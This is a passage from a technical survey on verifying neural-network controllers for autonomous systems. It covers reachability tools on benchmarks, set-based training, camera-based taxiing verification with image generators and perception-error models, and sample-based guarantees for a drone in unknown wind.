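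| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty here. The airplane has as many as the quadrotor, but its controller is faulty, and one run that violates the specification is enough to show this. CORA and JuliaReach also computed a reachable set around that run, because an ordinary simulation has numerical errors that prevent it from being a proof. No tool was best on every problem. CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but it could not verify the double pendulum, which JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach did after splitting the initial set.

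### A spacecraft that looks safe

In the docking case, one spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds. It must obey a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

The controller appeared to work in simulations, but CORA's reachable set grew so large that the tool returned "unknown". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is a nonlinear condition on four variables. The speed limit cannot fully explain the difficulty, because the reachable set grows regardless of which condition the tool later checks. The spacecraft's motion follows linear equations, which zonotopes handle well, so most of the growth probably comes from the network.

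The initial set also comes within 2 per cent of the speed limit. At its nearest corner, 99 metres from the target, the limit is 0.403 metres per second, and the highest initial speed is 0.396 metres per second. Even a small over-approximation would therefore include states that exceed the limit. JuliaReach proved the case in about 7 seconds after halving the range of initial velocities, which lowered the highest initial speed to 0.198 metres per second.

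Frequent decisions can also make a proof harder. In the cart-pole benchmark, a cart balances a pole for 10 seconds and the network acts every 0.02 seconds, so the tool must pass a set through the network 500 times. CORA proved this case only after shrinking the initial set to 40 per cent of its width in each direction, which leaves less than 3 per cent of its volume.

### The same controller, with opposite verdicts

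A network running on a digital computer issues commands at fixed intervals and holds each one until the next. Most of the tools model this directly, but immrax assumes *continuous feedback*, in which the command changes at every instant along with the state.

For one pendulum, the result depends on whether the network acts at intervals or continuously. The network must bring the pole from an angle of up to 1.175 radians to between 0 and 1 radian within half a second, then keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does this when it acts every 0.05 seconds. With continuous feedback, immrax found a run in which the pole is still outside that range after half a second.

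Both results can be correct, because they concern different closed loops. The version with outdated commands does better, possibly because the controller reduces its push as the pole picks up speed. If it updates its command only every 0.05 seconds, the stronger push lasts slightly longer and the pole arrives sooner.

The sampled model is closer to a real digital controller, but it assumes that each command takes effect at the moment of measurement, with no computation delay, and that the sampling intervals are perfectly regular. Since a timing change of at most 0.05 seconds can reverse the verdict, an engineer would need to include the real delays in the model before relying on the proof.

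Attitude control may be a second example, but the 2026 report is inconsistent about it. Its table lists a violation found by immrax, while the text beside it reports a proof.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The navigation benchmark compares two controllers for the same robot, which must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 seconds. The controllers have the same architecture but were trained differently. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first one safe and 2 seconds for the second. In 2025 the times were 423 and 2 seconds.

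The second controller comes from *set-based training*. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced the idea for networks that learn from labelled examples, and *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extended it to controllers. The extension starts from a standard algorithm that trains two networks, a policy and a critic, which estimates the total future reward of an action. At each state, training adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

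Set-based training replaces the single state with a zonotope of all states within a distance ε in each variable. It passes this zonotope through the policy to enclose all the actions the policy might choose there. In the simpler version of the method, training then tries to maximise

estimated reward of the central action − (η/ε) × sum of ln(width of the action set)

The sum runs over the components of the action, and η sets the weight of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, halving a width brings the same benefit whether the set is wide or narrow. The penalty applies to the enclosure, which a verifier also computes later. Training can reduce the penalty by making the policy less sensitive to small changes in the state, or by choosing policy weights for which the enclosure is more accurate.

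Wendl and colleagues report that their controllers remain verifiable with disturbances to the measured state up to nine times larger than with the other training methods. They also tested *adversarial training*, which exposes the network during training to individual disturbances chosen to mislead it. The resulting controllers did better against the kind of attack used in training, but their guaranteed performance, which has to account for all disturbances rather than one at a time, was no better than with standard training.

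The measure of guaranteed performance comes from CORA's reachable sets, so it reflects both the quality of the controller and the accuracy of the tool. The same research group at the Technical University of Munich develops CORA and the training method, and both use zonotopes, which makes results from other tools a useful check. The benefit of set-based training carries over to other tools, but its size depends heavily on the tool. On the navigation task, the training made CROWN-Reach about 6 times faster and CORA about 180 times faster. JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the set-trained controller.

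The simpler version of the method takes less than twice as long to train as the standard algorithm, and a version that also passes sets through the critic takes about five times as long. Set-based training also makes some controllers more cautious. For example, a simulated quadrotor that could move only up and down reached its target height more slowly. The penalty carries this risk because a policy that always chose the same action would have an action set of zero width.

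Set-based training does not prove that a controller is safe, so a verifier still has to check the result. Wendl and colleagues could show only that the controller for a simulated hopping robot held up better under attack, because the robot's motion is too complicated for current verifiers. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical* (2026) applies set-based training to barrier certificates and combines training and verification in a single process.

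### Noise, longer flights and wider starting sets

The quadrotor in the benchmark flies in still air with perfect sensors. Of the 12 benchmarks, only the unicycle, a small vehicle, includes an outside disturbance, an error of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration. None includes random noise.

With normally distributed noise, the reachable set could include every state after a single step. An engineer can cut the noise off at some level and treat any larger noise as a possible failure. For a total risk of 0.001 over 50 steps, each step may contribute 0.00002. The cut-off for a single noise variable is then about 4.3 standard deviations. But the reachable set still allows for 50 extreme gusts in a row, all in the same direction.

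If the system halves its deviation at every step, the reachable set extends to only about 7 standard deviations of the true state. If the deviation shrinks by just 1 per cent per step, the set extends to about 30 standard deviations after 50 steps. Only an extremely unlikely series of gusts would push the state that far. A barrier certificate or a finite abstraction can take that low probability into account, but a reachable set includes every possible run, however unlikely.

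The time limits are short, from 0.4 seconds for one double pendulum to 40 seconds for the docking spacecraft. A proof can cover all future time if the reachable set at one decision fits inside the set at an earlier decision, because the same sequence of sets then contains all later motion. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) looks for *forward-invariant sets*, which the system never leaves once it is inside. For the quadrotor, such a set would have to account for every variable the network uses. If these include horizontal position, a slow sideways drift could keep later reachable sets from fitting inside earlier ones, even at constant height.

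The proof also requires all six of the quadrotor's angles and rotation speeds to be exactly zero at the start, so it does not cover a launch from a surface that slopes by one degree. Allowing a range for each would raise the number of uncertain variables from six to twelve. If a tool then had to split every range in half, it would have 4,096 pieces to check instead of 64.

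## Taxiing by camera: when the controller sees images

The quadrotor's network receives the exact state, but many vehicles have to estimate their state from camera images. TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system, uses a single image to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller then uses the two estimates to steer the aircraft back to the line.

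To verify this loop, an engineer needs to know which images the camera could produce in each state. Equations describe the aircraft's motion but not these images. When the aircraft is two metres left of the line, the camera may capture worn paint, skid marks, shadows or a wet surface. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method models this variety mathematically.

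Requiring the proof to cover every possible image would not work either. TaxiNet's images have 360 by 200 colour pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and most combinations of values look nothing like a taxiway. Some of those images would almost certainly make the network steer the aircraft off the taxiway, so the proof would fail even for a good controller.

### Joining an image generator to the controller

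Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network to produce the images. They studied a smaller controller for the same task, on a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second down a runway. With p for the distance from the centre line in metres and θ for the heading error in degrees, the steering angle in degrees is

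φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

An aircraft parallel to the line and 5 metres from it therefore steers 3.7 degrees towards the line. The controller does not know p and θ, so it uses the network's estimates.

The image generator comes from a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of networks trained against each other. One produces images for given values of p and θ, and the other learns to distinguish them from the 10,000 flight simulator images in the training set. Because one state can correspond to many images, the generator also takes two *latent variables*, extra inputs that select among those images. They might determine, for example, whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

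Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs (p, θ and the two latent variables), which existing verifiers can handle. The proof then has three steps:

1. Divide the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables.
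3. Use these limits and the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, the set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and then stops changing, so the guarantee has no time limit.

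Several simplifications made this possible, and *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists two. Katz and colleagues reduced the images to 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers, and replaced the original generator with a simpler network that imitates it. After their first results, they also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced unrealistic images near the edge of the range. The proof therefore excludes 36 per cent of the original latent values.

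### How good is the image model?

The guarantee holds only for images the generator can make. To measure how much that leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black. The generator rarely, if ever, reproduces a real image exactly, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover even the training images. Verifying the controller for all images within some distance of a generated one could close this gap, and Katz and colleagues proposed this as future work.

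They also trained a generator that drew only the stretches of runway between the dashes of the centre line. The distance measure revealed this fault, which a verifier would not have detected. A worse image model can make a proof easier, because less variety leaves fewer images to check.

All the training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. Their proof does not cover fog or new markings unless the generator produces such images. It does cover persistent errors, because the calculation allows the most harmful latent values at every step.

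Verifiers now handle the joined network easily. The LinearizeNN benchmark in the 2026 verification competition uses this generator and controller. In each of its 60 problems, a tool must decide whether the network's output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula over a small region of the four inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools solved all 60, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. None of the problems covers a whole taxi run, and all use the generator's images.

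A harder benchmark in the same competition uses generators to produce images, up to 64 by 64 pixels, of a vehicle at a given distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The two best tools solved 20 of the 21 verification problems, 12 of them with counterexamples. A counterexample alone does not show whether the generator put the vehicle in the wrong place or the second network estimated the distance incorrectly. Any failure found with generated images would be ambiguous in the same way.

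For simple scenes, an engineer can calculate the images instead of learning them. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) divides a scene into objects, computes how each moves across the picture as the state changes, and bounds every pixel. Its tests use standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where a program draws each image by known rules. Camera images of a real taxiway are not produced by known rules. Newer methods can build photorealistic scenes from photographs, but in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) say that whether such scenes are sound image models is an open question.

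### Counting the errors of perception

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided modelling images at all. They ran the full TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and counted how often it was wrong. They sorted positions into five classes and headings into three. For the heading, the frequencies were:

| Actual heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
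|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

These frequencies replace both the camera and the network. Together with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft, they form a finite Markov model. A model checker can then compute the probability that the aircraft *eventually* leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the line. The size of TaxiNet does not matter, because the model contains only its error frequencies.

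In the model, an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight turns right by mistake with probability 0.27, mostly because TaxiNet estimates that it is heading left. It is then right of the line and heading right. From there it turns right again with probability 0.037, which counts as exceeding 35 degrees and is therefore a failure. The probability of failing this way within two steps is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent. The model of the aircraft's motion is crude, since any second turn in the same direction is a failure, so the result is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents.

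One such comparison tested a *run-time guard*, which rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a separate set of images to find patterns of activity inside the network that had always accompanied large errors. When an image produces one of these patterns, the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The guard accepted 82.1 per cent of the images, and on those accuracy rose from 62 to 66 per cent for position and from 70 to 76 per cent for heading. In the two-step example, the guard cuts the probability of failure from 0.98 to 0.43 per cent.

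If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But in fog, each picture would look much like the last. The guard might then reject all ten, or accept all ten if fog produces none of the patterns it checks for.

The frequencies are also only estimates. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the answer "right", but by the rule of three the true probability could be as high as 0.14 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second tool to calculate confidence intervals for the final result from the counts. That tool could handle only four time steps within two hours, while the model checker, which did not calculate intervals, needed less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

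### Errors that persist

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that operating conditions match the test data and do not change over time. Their model also draws the perception error independently at each step, although successive images from a moving aircraft are very similar. In the two-step example, the same shadow could cause both wrong turns. If errors tended to occur together, the same error frequencies could produce a failure probability of up to 3.7 per cent, almost four times the model's figure.

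Persistent errors do more harm than random ones because they do not average out. If new markings make the network estimate the aircraft's position 3 metres too far to the right, the steering formula above makes the aircraft settle 3 metres left of the line. If the error instead varied randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 metres and a new value every second, the aircraft would typically stray by only about 0.9 metres.

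In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of lasting differences in light. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark, and heading accuracy was 91 per cent on the bright images and 54 per cent on the dark ones. They built a Markov model for each condition and combined two periods of 20 steps. The aircraft starts on the line, heading straight, with probability at least 0.9.

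| Lighting | Worst-case probability of leaving the safe range |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| mixed afresh at every step | 0.307 |

The older method, shown in the last row, pools all the images. It overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and greatly understates it in the dark.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for light that changes in an unknown order. The rule requires a set of starting distributions from which every kind of period has a probability of failure of at most ε and, if there is no failure, ends with a distribution in the same set. The probability of failure over k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.03, the bound for ten periods is 26 per cent.

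This handles persistent conditions only if someone has identified them and collected images under each. For example, a data set with no images of fog can't be used to estimate error frequencies in fog. Within each period, the model still treats errors at successive steps as independent.

### A bound for the whole trip

*Conformal prediction* bounds perception error without a model of the images. Suppose engineers measure the error on 99 occasions and sort the results. If a new error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest measured error is at least 95 per cent. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors, provided the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering the 100 occasions would not change their joint probabilities.

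Successive images from one trip are not exchangeable. A simple remedy is to compute a separate bound for each time step and add up the risks. For 50 steps and 95 per cent confidence overall, each bound must hold with probability 99.9 per cent. This requires at least 999 recorded trips. With exactly 999, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

Engineers can instead treat each trip as one measurement and record only its worst error. Errors may then persist within a trip, as long as the trips are exchangeable. In the steering formula, a heading error of one degree has the same effect as a position error of 0.59 metres, so one number can represent both. Suppose the worst combined error is at most 4 metres in 95 of 99 trips. An aircraft that starts on the line and heading straight will stay within about 4.1 metres of the line if its errors stay within this limit, whatever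 order they occur in. At least 95 per cent of new trips should therefore stay within that distance.

The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 trips engineers might have recorded. For about one set in twenty, the true figure is below 91 per cent. Changing the controller can also invalidate the bound, because the aircraft may then visit states where perception is worse.

A single bound on perception error for the whole trip can be very loose if perception is poor only in some places. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets the bound depend on the vehicle's state because, for example, camera images may blur at high speed. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends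 this to regions defined by several state variables. An optimiser chooses regions that make the bounds tight, and a reachability tool then allows for every error within those bounds.

The reachable set often overlaps several regions with different bounds, and following each branch separately soon takes too long. Geng and colleagues therefore merge similar branches, which makes the set somewhat larger but keeps the computation manageable. They tested the method on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images, and on a model racing car that uses laser measurements. In both cases the reachable sets were significantly smaller than those from an earlier method whose bounds depend on time.

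With *perception contracts*, engineers first work out how accurate perception must be for the loop to be safe, then use data to check whether the network is that accurate. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers used such contracts to find safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle for automated landing. A network verifier cannot prove that a network meets its contract, because the contract refers to the aircraft's true position, which the image alone does not define.

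### Checking a new environment

Both conformal bounds and error frequencies can fail when conditions change. Peper and colleagues try to measure whether this has happened. They first build an interval MDP whose probability ranges come from recorded perception errors, and use it to compute a guaranteed minimum probability of success. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate how likely it is that the new error probabilities fall within the old ranges. The final guarantee combines the minimum probability of success with the confidence that the model behind it still applies.

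Peper and colleagues tested this check on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. In four tests with an unchanged environment, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten tests with a large constant error in the estimates, it was zero. These ten were easy cases for the check, because the vehicle succeeded in at most about half of its attempts. They left out smaller changes because they could not establish whether the model still applied, so the tests do not show how the check would respond to thin fog.

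The overall confidence is also the median over all the cells of the model, so up to half the cells may fit the new environment less well. For an aircraft, these could include cells near the edge of the taxiway. Using the lowest value instead would be safer, but cells with little data would then dominate the result.

The check needs estimates recorded in the new environment, along with the vehicle's true positions. To apply it to an aircraft taxiing in fog, engineers would first have to collect images in fog, either on a real taxiway or in a simulator they trust to reproduce fog accurately.

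## A drone in unknown wind: guarantees from data

The heated room's finite model started from a formula for the noise. A drone's designers rarely have such a formula for the wind, but they may have recorded gusts or a simulator that generates them. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that needs only samples of the wind's effect. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) extends it.

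Their simulated drone has six state variables, a position and a velocity along each of three axes. It has to reach a target region within 64 time steps without entering an obstacle. The method assumes that engineers know the drone's own dynamics exactly and that these are linear. Along one axis, with position p, velocity v and a command u between −4 and 4, they are:

p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k) + 0.5 u(k) + wind

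v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k) + wind

Each equation has its own wind term, whose distribution is unknown.

### Aiming at a point

The method divides the states into 25,515 cells. Each action in the finite model targets the centre of a cell, and the controller computes the two successive commands that would take the drone exactly there in still air. For example, commands of 2 and then −2 move the drone 2 units along an axis from rest and stop it there. An action is available in a cell only if the drone can reach the target from every state in that cell without exceeding its command limits.

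With wind, the drone ends up at the target point plus a random deviation, wherever in the cell it started. The width of the cell therefore doesn't widen the probability intervals, which only have to allow for the limited amount of data. In the heated room, the intervals had to cover a range of starting temperatures. This difference helps explain how a coarse grid over six variables can give a useful guarantee, when the grids in the 2025 tool competition gave none for more than four. The program can also reuse the same wind samples for every action by shifting them to each target point.

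The resulting controller consists of a table of target points and a formula for computing the commands. A neural network would not aim at cell centres, so a verifier would again have to bound how its commands vary within each cell.

### From samples to an interval

Suppose 25 of 100 wind samples would carry the drone into a particular cell. This gives an estimated transition probability of 0.25, although the true value could be quite different.

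Badings and colleagues bound the probability of landing in the cell with the *scenario approach*, which replaces a requirement about all possible disturbances with one constraint per sample and then bounds the probability that the solution fails for a new disturbance. For the drone, the solution is the smallest scaled copy of the cell that contains the 25 samples inside the cell. This copy fits within the cell, so a lower limit on its probability is also a lower limit for the cell. Enlarging the copy until it includes the nearest sample outside the cell makes it bigger than the cell, which gives the upper limit.

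Nobody has to compute these copies, because the limits depend only on the counts. If N is the number of samples and β the permitted probability that the interval is wrong, the limits are the two values of p that solve

P( at least 25 of 100 samples land in the cell ) = β / 2N

P( at most 25 of 100 samples land in the cell ) = β / 2N

where each sample lands there with probability p. For β = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.00005, and the interval runs from 0.108 to 0.443. With 800 of 3,200 samples in the cell, it shrinks to about 0.22 to 0.29.

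If all 100 samples land in the cell, the lower limit is 0.00005^(1/100), or 0.906. Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative, would give a lower limit of only 0.837, because it allows the same margin of 0.163 however many samples land in the cell. It does slightly better when about half of them do, but safety usually depends on probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The scenario interval is still wider than necessary. The classical Clopper–Pearson interval for a proportion uses β/2 in place of β/2N, which raises the limit from 0.906 to 0.948. It is valid here because the engineers fix the cells before drawing any samples.

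### Cells that no sample reached

If no sample lands in a cell, Badings and colleagues set its probability to zero, although the theorem gives an upper limit of 0.094 when N = 100. The difference matters most when all 100 samples land in one safe cell. The interval for that cell extends down to 0.906, but every other cell has probability zero and the total must be 1, so a safe landing has probability 1 in the model.

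The size of the drone's model shows how often this happens. The model has 9.5 million transitions with 25 samples and 24.0 million with 12,800, so the smaller model treats about 60 per cent of the larger model's transitions as impossible. With 3,200 samples the share falls to about 1 per cent. Strictly, the guarantee holds only if the drone never reaches the cells that the samples missed. Using the theorem's upper limits for those cells would remove this condition, but it would also lower the guaranteed probability and enlarge the model.

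### Results by sample size

Badings and colleagues started with 25 samples and kept doubling the number, up to 12,800. Under strong turbulence, the guaranteed probability of success reached their goal of 0.75 with 3,200 samples. Building and solving that model took about five and a half minutes. The controller chose a longer, wider route around the obstacles, whereas under weak turbulence it took a short, narrow one.

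They compared this with an ordinary MDP that uses the observed fractions as if they were exact. For each sample size, they ran both controllers 10,000 times in simulation. The controller from the ordinary MDP succeeded much less often than its model predicted, while the one from the interval MDP always succeeded at least as often as guaranteed.

Optimisation makes the errors in point estimates worse. A manoeuvre with a 4 per cent risk of collision has a 36 per cent chance of showing no collisions in 25 samples. If ten such manoeuvres are available and their estimates are independent, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will have an estimated risk of zero, and value iteration will tend to choose it.

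A simulated spacecraft docking task with four state variables shows how the guarantee improves with more data:

| Samples | Guaranteed, normal noise | Simulated | Guaranteed, ten times the variance | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The controller's simulated performance barely changes, so most of the improvement comes from knowing the noise better. An existing method that plans directly on samples, without allowing for sampling error, predicted 0.88 for normal noise and achieved 0.83. With the stronger noise, it predicted 0.40 and achieved 0.19.

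### Confidence is not probability

A guarantee from data involves two probabilities. A future run of the system is safe with probability at least p, and this bound holds with confidence 1 − β over the samples the engineers happened to draw.

In another test, one satellite has to approach a second and avoid a third. Badings and colleagues chose an overall confidence of 95 per cent and obtained a guaranteed success probability of 0.56, compared with 0.74 in simulation. The confidence level applies to the guarantee itself. Leaving aside the problem of empty cells, if many teams repeated the procedure with fresh samples, at least 95 per cent of them would get a valid lower bound on the probability of success. A bound of 0.56 still allows a failure probability of up to 0.44.

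High confidence is cheap, while a high probability is expensive. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, give a general formula for the scenario approach. For a problem with n adjustable numbers, it is enough to have

N ≥ (2/ε) × ( ln(1/β) + n )

samples, where ε is the permitted probability that a new sample violates the constraints. A quadratic certificate in six variables has 28 coefficients. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, it needs about 10,200 samples. Reducing β to 10⁻²⁰ raises this to only 14,800, but reducing ε to 0.0001 raises it to more than a million. A claim of 99.99999999 per cent confidence may therefore say very little about safety.

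The confidence must also cover every interval in the model at once, but the drone's β of 0.01 applies to each interval separately. The model has more than 25,000 different intervals, and adding up their error probabilities gives a bound above 250, so the theorem provides no overall confidence for the drone. Getting 95 per cent overall confidence from the theorem would require a β of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, which would make a typical interval about 1.6 times as wide at 3,200 samples.

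Repeated attempts also raise the risk of a false guarantee. The procedure doubles the number of samples from 25 up to 12,800, which allows up to ten attempts. If each carries a 5 per cent risk, the total risk could be as high as 50 per cent. Dividing β, the risk allowed per attempt, by ten keeps the total at or below 5 per cent and requires few extra samples.

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that, if the procedure accepts a system, the system is safe with at least the stated probability. This limits how often the procedure accepts an unsafe system, but it can be mistaken for a limit on the share of accepted systems that are unsafe. Suppose 1,000 teams each submit a controller, only ten controllers are safe enough, and δ is 0.05. The procedure could accept about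 50 of the 990 unsafe controllers, so even if it accepted all ten safe ones, about five out of six accepted controllers would be unsafe.

### What replaces the missing model

Samari and colleagues count a few hundred articles on guarantees from data and find far more work on systems without random noise than with it. Every method replaces the missing knowledge with some other assumption.

**Lipschitz bounds** can handle unknown dynamics. Engineers start the machine in many states, record where it goes and check a safety condition at each state. If the condition holds by a large enough margin, a Lipschitz constant extends the result to nearby states, as in the mesh check of the pendulum's certificate. For a system without noise, the guarantee needs no confidence level, but it does depend on the constant being correct. Data can refute an assumed constant if two nearby samples differ by too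 much, but cannot confirm it, because a steeper change could lie between the samples.

Gaussian-process models learn the dynamics as a curve with an error band that widens where data are scarce. The band is reliable only if the true dynamics are as smooth as the model assumes. Data can refute this assumption but not prove it. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, point out that two such methods also assume additive noise that is either bounded or has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Ordinary samples reveal little about rare extremes. A gust that occurs once in 100,000 steps has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 10,000 samples.

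**Barrier certificates from data**, in the version by Wu and colleagues, need neither the grid nor the smoothness constant, but they require known dynamics. In one of their methods, a program searches for a function h that is at most zero outside the safe set. For every safe state x and every sampled disturbance, h at the next state must be at least γ h(x), for a fixed γ between 0 and 1. A system that starts where h is positive then stays there unless a new disturbance breaks this condition.

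If that happens with probability at most ε per step, the system stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. For that bound to be 95 per cent over 64 steps, ε must be about 0.0008. The scenario formula then gives a sample size of about 105,000 for a quadratic certificate in six variables, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶.

Engineers can partly check the known dynamics by looking in flight data for wind that varies with the drone's commands, which real wind should not do. They usually obtain wind samples by subtracting the predicted motion from the measured motion, so an error in the drone's mass would appear as wind of this kind.

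Wu and colleagues also identify a possible gap in several earlier proofs for stochastic systems. These proofs use an inequality that holds for a certificate fixed in advance, but they apply it to one chosen using the same data. As with the drone's manoeuvres, the search may favour a certificate that performs well only on those samples, so the proofs need a further argument.

**Distributionally robust methods** consider every noise distribution within some distance of the observed one and guarantee safety for the worst of them. The main assumption is that the true distribution lies within this distance. New samples can show that the distance is far too small, but they may miss a difference that appears only in rare gusts. Engineers can choose a larger distance to allow for some change in the wind, but this lowers the guaranteed probability of safety.

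Under some assumptions about the structure of a drone's dynamics, engineers need very little data. If a six-variable drone with three commands is exactly linear and there is no noise, one flight with as few as nine recorded steps can determine its dynamics. The data must be rich enough, which engineers can check by computing the rank of a matrix. Further measurements can show that the drone is not linear in the conditions they cover.

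### Independent samples and changing wind

The intervals require independent samples from the distribution the drone will meet in flight. Samari and colleagues note that this usually means taking each sample from a separate run. This is slow and expensive on a real machine, so such methods mainly suit simulators, where the guarantee applies to the simulated wind.

Samples from a single flight are easier to collect, but successive gusts resemble each other. Suppose neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9, which decays exponentially as the time between readings grows. An average of 3,200 readings is then only about as accurate as an average of 168 independent ones. Even a million readings from one afternoon provide information only about that afternoon's weather.

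Collecting samples on different days makes the data more independent, but successive gusts within a flight may still be related. In the finite model, the gust at each step is independent of the one before. Badings and colleagues generate the drone's turbulence with the Dryden model, a standard description in which gusts build up and fade over time, so this assumption is doubtful even in simulation. Adding the current gust to the state would fix the problem but would also add variables to the grid.

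The wind must also have the same distribution everywhere, since the method uses the same samples for every cell. But turbulence may be stronger near a building, where collisions are most likely. Engineers can test for this by comparing samples from different places.

Badings and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed noise distribution may be unrealistic, but leave open how much their guarantee would weaken if the distribution changed. If the weather changed the probability of every event in a two-step move by at most one percentage point, the guaranteed success probability could fall, at worst, by one point per move. The drone makes 32 such moves, so the guarantee could fall by 32 points, from 0.75 to 0.43.

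Detecting such a small change takes time. If dangerous gusts rise from 1 to 2 per cent of readings, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate needs about 1,200 independent readings to detect the increase nine times out of ten. By then the drone may have made many flights in the new conditions.

### How much data more variables require

In the drone's model, an action leads to about 20 different cells on average, so 3,200 samples provide about 160 for each. If the wind scattered the drone evenly over three cells along each of the six axes, there would be 729 possible cells, with only four or five samples each. For a cell with four samples, the lower limit is about 2 per cent of the estimated probability and the upper limit is almost six times the estimate. If a fifth of the cells were dangerous, the intervals would allow a worst case in which nearly all the probability fell on those cells,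 making the guarantee worthless even though the drone would land safely four times out of five.

Lipschitz methods need samples throughout the state space. If the state has six variables that each range over one unit, a grid needs about 3.4 trillion points for every state to be within 0.01 of one, and engineers would have to start the drone at each point.

Zhang and Soudjani assume neither known dynamics nor a particular type of noise. They estimate the distribution of the next state by smoothing over recorded transitions, then build an interval MDP from the result. Their method also estimates the Lipschitz constant that determines how fine the grid must be. With n data points and d state variables, the errors in both estimates shrink in proportion to

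n^(−1/(3+d))

Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data with one variable, 512 times as much with six and 32,768 times as much with twelve. When the drone's dynamics are known, halving the width of a transition interval takes about four times as many samples, whatever the dimension.

The convergence result is also asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. It does not give the size of the error after a given number of flights, so engineers cannot use it alone to certify a particular drone.

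## Learned pilots with a safety filter: verifying the safeguard in place of the policy

The methods so far either verify a learned controller or construct another to replace it. Engineers can also leave the learned controller unverified and add a *safety filter*, a smaller component that checks each action and replaces the unsafe ones. If they can prove that the filter keeps the machine safe whatever the controller does, they don't need to analyse the controller.

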